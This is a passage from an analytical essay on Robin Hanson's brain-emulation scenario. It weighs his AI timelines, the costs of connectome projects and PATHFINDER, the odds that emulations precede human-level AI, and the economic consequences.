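Hanson has continued to expect human-level AI to take a long time. In an interview with AI Impacts, he put it at least a century away. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of 2150 and said he would happily bet against its arrival within thirty years. He recalled leaving physics for AI in 1983 because of impressive demonstrations, and said that similar ones had appeared every decade since 1950. He thought emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first, a much weaker claim than the book's assumption. A chapter title for one of his podcast interviews gives a shorter range, referring to full human-level AI in the next 60–90 years. The chapter list is reproduced on the page for The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*.

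Hanson is also less definite about which kind of AI will transform the economy. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects AI to dominate the economy within a few centuries, "perhaps" as emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms". In *AI is Acceleration*, on Overcoming Bias, he treats AIs and emulations together and says that recent events haven't taught people much more about AI's social impact. He gives no date there for human-level AI.

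Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk called *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. The talk suggests that he still finds the scenario worth studying, even if he doubts that emulations will come first. By September 2026 his blog posts were mainly about culture and morality.

### When emulations might arrive

Recent estimates of when human emulation will arrive are decades later than the earliest ones for AI. In a 2023 Foresight Institute session, Hanson suggested that the age of emulations could begin in the next century. An Asimov Press article predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within its readers' lifetimes, probably in the next few decades but not the next few years. Its author took up the subject partly hoping that emulation would make advanced AI safer, but is now less sure that it will because AI is developing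 so fast.

AI is already making part of the work cheaper. Nearly all of the Wellcome Trust's 2023 cost estimate for a mouse connectome was for correcting the tracing of neurons by hand. Imaging accounted for only $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. If software could do all the correcting for almost nothing, the total cost would fall by more than 95%, but the imaging would still take about five years unless the project bought more microscopes.

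Google Research's PATHFINDER is a step towards this. According to Asimov Press, it can check about 67,200 cubic microns of traced tissue an hour. At that rate, checking a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take around 850 years, so a five-year project would need about 170 copies running at once, which seems manageable. A human brain would need more than 2,000 times as many, or at least 340,000.

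Emulation also needs cell models, which better tracing doesn't supply. AI could help engineers build these too. They could train a network to predict how a cell responds to its inputs and use it as the model, even if nobody could explain how the cell works. But they would first need recordings from enough living cells, and those experiments take time however good the software is.

To see roughly what these dates imply, suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2070, and cheap emulations at any time from 2050 to 2090, independently of each other. The chance that emulations come first is then one in eight, well above the 1% that Hanson thinks justifies a book. But in those cases emulations would arrive only about seven years before human-level AI on average. Other AI would probably be well past halfway to human level by the time emulations arrived, contrary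 to Hanson's assumption.

### Why a narrow lead is not enough

Hanson's scenario requires other AI to be far from human level when emulations arrive, because emulated researchers would work on AI too. At the pace his respondents reported, AI covers 5–10% of the distance to human level every 20 years. If AI advanced by the same amount per economic doubling as before, a year of monthly doublings would bring 180 years' worth of progress, or 45–90% of the distance. Starting from 40%, AI would reach human level in 8 to 16 months, which is close to the year or two that Hanson allows for the whole era. Starting from 90%, it would take about 6 to 12 weeks.

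If AI reached human level before emulations did, most of the demand for emulated labour might never appear. Suppose an emulated accountant costs $10,000 a year to run, and other software does the same work for $2,000. No employer would pay more than $2,000 for her work, so her owner would lose at least $8,000 a year on every copy. Emulations could still do jobs that other AI did badly, and copying would push wages down there as Hanson describes, but those jobs might be a small part of the economy.

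Some of Hanson's economic predictions, if they are right, would hold for AI even if nobody ever scanned a brain. He argues that a typical factory produces value equal to its own cost within a few months, but that the economy can't double that fast today because factories can't make workers. Any AI that can replace human workers would remove this limit. In *AI is Acceleration*, he makes the same argument about wages, predicting that human pay would fall to the cost of running an AI.

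His predictions about the workers are harder to apply to an economy built on other AI, because they depend on emulations having human minds, and most workers in that economy would not have human minds.

People might still make emulations, perhaps to outlive their bodies or to study the brain. They would be just as easy to copy and just as hard to redesign. But nobody would need to choose a thousand star workers and fill the economy with their copies. Hanson could therefore be right about what an emulation is like and still be wrong about the society emulations would live in.

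### How AI would change the length of the era

Advanced AI could both bring emulations sooner and shorten the time needed to understand them. Suppose that without it, emulations would take 20 years of laboratory work and then 20 years of computer work, and that understanding them deeply would take another ten years of study on computers. If AI made all the computer work, including that study, ten times faster but did not speed up the laboratory work, emulations would arrive after 22 years instead of 40, and deep understanding would follow one year later instead of ten.

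The era shrinks in this example because researchers can study an emulation entirely in software, but they need scans and recordings from real brains to build one. Understanding could come before emulation if AI explained brains from the same recordings that engineers needed for their cell models. Or AI might build accurate cell models without explaining anything, and then emulations would still be as poorly understood when they arrived as Hanson expects.

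Brain emulations might not stay unmodified for long, even if no person came to understand them. An AI trained on scans of many brains and the results of many tweaks might learn to predict which larger changes would work, much as genome language models learned to generate working viruses. It would need far more data than those models had, and someone would have to run the altered minds to collect it.
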